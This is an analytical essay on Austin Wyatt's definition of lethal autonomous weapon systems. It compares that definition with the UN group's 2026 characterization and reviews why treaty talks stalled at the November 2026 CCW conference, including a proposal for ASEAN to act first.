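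Wyatt also keeps the word "lethal", although he argues that it leaves out weapons with less harmful ammunition. His definition deserves the same defence as the campaigners', because only the name refers to killing. The rest requires that a platform decide whether to fire, which could include firing a net, so he could have dropped "lethal" without changing what the definition covers. Undark reports that an American drone, DroneHunter, chases other drones and catches them in nets once a person has authorised the hunt, and that its makers are developing a version that destroys them with munitions. If either version started hunting without authorisation, it would make the same kind of decision, and Wyatt's reasoning gives no ground for treating the two differently.

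The vagueness of "active decision" is more serious. Wyatt cites Roff's criticism that the Pentagon's terms "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation, but his own term is too, because he offers no test for telling an active decision from an automatic one. Two engineers could agree on everything the Super aEgis II does and still disagree about whether it decides. Wyatt himself is unsure whether the gun is autonomous or highly automated.

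Wyatt's best reply is that he built the definition for analysis and discussion. A researcher tracking the spread of a technology can work with a rough threshold, especially with two further categories for weapons that fall short of it. Those categories also resolve much of the complaint about supervised weapons. The reply is more convincing for the thesis than for the article, which is concerned with regulation. In the article, Wyatt discusses a basic definition by the legal scholar Maya Brehm, "a weapon system with sensors, algorithms and effectors". He finds this kind of definition useful for scholars but thinks regulation needs one that is more detailed and easier to apply. His own definition is more detailed but not much easier to apply, because it lacks a measure of decision-making.

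Wyatt has not always given the same definition. In a July 2020 interview with the University of New South Wales, he said he used "a function-based definition" in his research, then gave Reaching Critical Will's wording almost exactly, including the phrase "without meaningful human control". The two definitions would classify some weapons differently. Reaching Critical Will's is not limited to platforms, so it could cover a Harop in autonomous mode. It could also cover a supervised gun if the supervisor had too little time or information for meaningful control, whereas Wyatt's own wording excludes any supervised gun. Later in the interview, he said that nobody agreed on what meaningful human control would look like, so the definition he had given has no clear boundary.

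The interview wording may be a slip or the result of careless editing, since Wyatt used the platform wording both before and after it. When his book came out in November 2021, UNSW described LAWS as weapon delivery platforms that can analyse their environment and actively decide whether to fire "independently of humans". This version omits "fully" and the reference to supervision. Read literally, it could include a gun that makes its own decision while a sailor watches, so the Phalanx could count as a LAWS again. But the description comes from the university's publicity for the book, so it is weak evidence that Wyatt had changed his mind.

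## Does disagreement over definitions explain why the arms control talks stalled?

Wyatt calls the dispute over definitions "one of the key reasons" why efforts to agree on banning the weapons before anyone fields them had stalled.

Wyatt argues that a government building a weapon has a reason to promote a definition that excludes it, because the definition determines which weapons a rule covers. His main example is China's 2018 proposal, which would have excluded almost everything in development. He expects states to keep disagreeing over definitions for at least as long as they are debating a ban.

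He also thinks supporters of a ban want different things. He counted 19 countries that publicly backed an outright ban on development, but wrote that they understood "fully autonomous weapons" in different ways. One government might have been thinking of existing sentry guns, and another of a learning machine that nobody had built. Wyatt doesn't show how any of the 19 differed, so this is the least supported part of his argument.

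Wyatt concludes that any regulation without an agreed definition would be vulnerable from the start, because a state accused of breaking the rules could reply that its weapon was merely automated. He compares the problem to that of terrorism, which still had no universal definition almost 20 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases, he writes, people broadly agree on the outline but argue over the specifics, mostly for political reasons.

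Wyatt's comparison with terrorism only partly supports his argument. Talks on a comprehensive UN convention against terrorism have been stuck for more than two decades, largely over the definition. But states have concluded separate treaties against hijacking, hostage-taking and terrorist bombings, which describe the forbidden act and don't need a general definition of terrorism. A similar approach might work for autonomous weapons, such as a rule against those that target people.

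Wyatt offers little evidence that disagreement over definitions caused the delay. To support his claim that it hampers efforts to ban or regulate the weapons, he cites a 2019 Human Rights Watch news release whose headline, "Russia, US Oppose Treaty Negotiations", suggests a different cause. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, also wrote that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the talks. But states still reached some agreement without one. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, noted that they had agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force.

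### Standards instead of a ban

Wyatt proposed developing "objective, replicable, and agreeable standards" for deciding whether a weapon is autonomous, automated or something else, rather than arguing only about a ban. The standards would measure how far a system controls each of its critical functions without people. If some states kept blocking this work at the UN, he wanted regional security organisations to take it over, starting with a definition agreed between middle powers. The body of the article names no organisation, but a footnote refers to his 2018 article with Galliott about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, also proposes basing regulation on a practical definition, but expresses caution about calls to abandon the existing talks.

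Wyatt weakens the case for this remedy when he describes the differences that sustain the debate as "primarily political in nature" and accepts, following Jenks, that measurable standards probably wouldn't unblock the CCW talks. If states disagree because they want to protect their own weapons, they can disagree about a measurement for the same reason. Wyatt answers that almost seven years of talks had produced neither a definition nor a standard, while the technology kept advancing. On that view, even if standards couldn't change the politics, they would be worth having ready in case it changed.

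In his thesis, Wyatt also gives his own reasons for opposing a pre-emptive ban. The technology is dual-use, and civilian industry develops much of it for products such as self-driving cars. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group is named, also already requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful.

Neither objection depends on the definition of LAWS. A government that found them convincing would oppose a ban even if every state agreed on a definition, so better definitions would not remove opposition like Wyatt's.

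### The description that states agreed on

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a characterization of LAWS by consensus. That same day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt.

Paragraph 25 of the group's report describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it "in a way that results in loss of life", all "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law at the University of Exeter, calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the wording a mixed success, because it leaves important questions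 open.

The wording had changed several times. In November 2024 the group provisionally accepted "an integrated combination" that could identify "and/or" select targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, required a "functionally integrated combination" that could both identify and select them. The final version dropped the word "integrated".

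Sari thinks the change from "functional integration" to "operating together" matters. The old phrase suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station might send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have been part of the system. "Operating together" is a looser test. The GGE's Chair said that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently, but Sari doubts that the meaning is the same.

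He gives the example of a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, software elsewhere analyses the data and a separate weapon attacks. The parts that do each job may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the LAWS. The word "capable" widens the text further because, read literally, it could include a sensor that has never contributed to an autonomous attack but could. States might then have to put equipment that isn't a weapon through the legal review required by Article 36, and Sari finds it unclear whether they intended this.

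Wyatt's definition doesn't cover a network that splits the work between machines, because it requires a single platform to analyse its surroundings and decide whether to fire. Suppose a drone films a vehicle, a distant computer identifies it as a tank, and a launcher on a truck fires a missile at it, all without human involvement. The drone doesn't fire and the launcher doesn't analyse anything, so neither is a LAWS under Wyatt's definition. Under the GGE's wording, the drone, computer and launcher together would count as a LAWS if the attack could kill the tank's crew. The GGE's text also doesn't exclude munitions, so it could cover a Harop in autonomous mode. But Wyatt wants to track how the weapons spread, and a single platform is easier to count and inspect than a combination that changes with each attack.

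Neither definition clearly covers software that only recommends targets to people. SIPRI found that an earlier draft of the GGE's text would not cover AI decision-support systems, such as those Israel reportedly used in Gaza. The looser final wording might cover these systems if they could also pass targets directly to a weapon.

The phrase about loss of life makes killing part of the definition, although Wyatt objects to defining these weapons by lethality. Sari's (2026) working paper on target selection quotes an earlier version by the Chair without this condition. The final text would exclude a drone that hunts other drones and catches them in nets, no matter how independently it chose them.

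It is also unclear whether the text covers the Phalanx. The gun can identify, select and engage a missile by itself, but destroying a missile doesn't normally kill anyone. However, the gun can also fire at crewed aircraft, and the text defines a system only by what it can do. A government could also argue that a sailor who watches the gun and chooses not to stop it is intervening. The Pentagon's definition settles that point by expressly including weapons with an override. The GGE's formula doesn't mention such weapons, and it keeps the verbs "select" and "engage", which Roff had found open to interpretation in the American definition.

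Organisations that want a treaty still thought the text was good enough to start negotiations from. In August the ICRC had called the draft characterization a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to narrow it. After the session, Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted report didn't reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

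### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide whether to negotiate. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed before the conference that negotiations begin. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, proposed two years to negotiate a legally binding protocol, a new treaty attached to the CCW.

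The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States argued that international law already provides a framework for governing warfare. Russia had not publicly stated its position beforehand but had previously resisted binding agreements. A Human Rights Watch campaigner told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany had proposed negotiating an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

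Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, a day late.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed over the final days. It appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposed mandate in brackets, marking them as disputed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term few people seemed to understand, and overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".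 At about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This is true insofar as either can still block a treaty, but the United States did not get its five-year timetable or a commitment that the result would be non-binding. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

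Support for new rules has grown since Wyatt wrote, but his figure of 19 countries is hard to compare with the figures from 2026. He took it from a list the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published in October 2017, which was more than two years old when he used it and counted only states calling for a complete ban. Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Such an instrument could ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so a state can support one without wanting a general ban.

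Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign's worldwide count is higher still, at 130 countries. That is more than the CCW's 128 members, so it must include states with no vote in the convention. The number of states willing to negotiate from the GGE's text is a better guide to agreement on a treaty's content. In August, Stop Killer Robots put that number at more than 70, including 66 CCW members. Those 66 governments had at least accepted a common starting point, which makes Wyatt's complaint about divided supporters less convincing than it was in 2020.

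### Political will or hidden disagreement?

The events of 2026 suggest that a lack of political will and the consensus rule were bigger obstacles than the missing definition. States had provisionally agreed on a characterization in 2024 and adopted one in September 2026, yet 11 weeks later they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In Løvold's account, the final arguments were about whether to negotiate, whether the result would be binding and whether it would contain prohibitions, rather than about what a LAWS is. The American argument that existing law is sufficient would apply under any definition. Supporters of binding rules would probably have won if a two-thirds vote had been enough.

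But delegations may have been able to agree in September only because the GGE's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, so accepting paragraph 25 committed no government to giving up a weapon. The Chair also chose words that delegations would find easier to accept. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiations. If a prohibition is later based on the text, each government will have a reason to argue that its own weapons don't "operate together" in the relevant sense, or that its operators do intervene.

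This supports Wyatt's argument that states choose definitions to protect their weapons, but it undermines his account of why the talks stalled. Governments that don't want to be bound by a treaty can use a dispute over definitions to avoid one, but they can also accept a definition and still refuse the treaty. An agreed definition in 2020 would probably not have produced a treaty by itself. However, if a treaty is adopted with paragraph 25 unchanged, states could still accept the same rule and disagree about which weapons it covers, as Wyatt predicted.

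### Could ASEAN go first?

Wyatt proposed turning to regional organisations if resistance from certain states made progress at the UN impossible, which is close to what happened in November. ASEAN has not taken up the role he suggested. Its defence ministers issued a joint statement on cooperation in military AI in February 2025, but ASEAN does not appear to have adopted a common definition of autonomous weapons.

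Only four Southeast Asian states take part in the GGE, which gives the others a reason to want a regional forum. But it also leaves most of the region's governments without a delegation in Geneva that has experience of the dispute, so ASEAN would start with less expertise than the GGE, which it was meant to replace.

ASEAN also decides by consensus, so a single member could block a definition. Agreement might still be easier than in Geneva, because none of the seven states Wyatt listed as developing autonomous weapons belongs to ASEAN. But its members buy weapons, and a government that had just bought loitering munitions would have the same reason as China to prefer a definition that excluded its own weapons.

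Some observers and former military officials want states to be open to getting around the consensus rule by starting a new process elsewhere, according to The News International. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, when they concluded a treaty outside the CCW without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty of this kind could include binding rules from the start, whereas Wyatt's regional proposal begins with a definition alone. Neither would bind the main producers unless they joined, so an ASEAN definition would be most useful for helping members decide which weapons to import and on what conditions.
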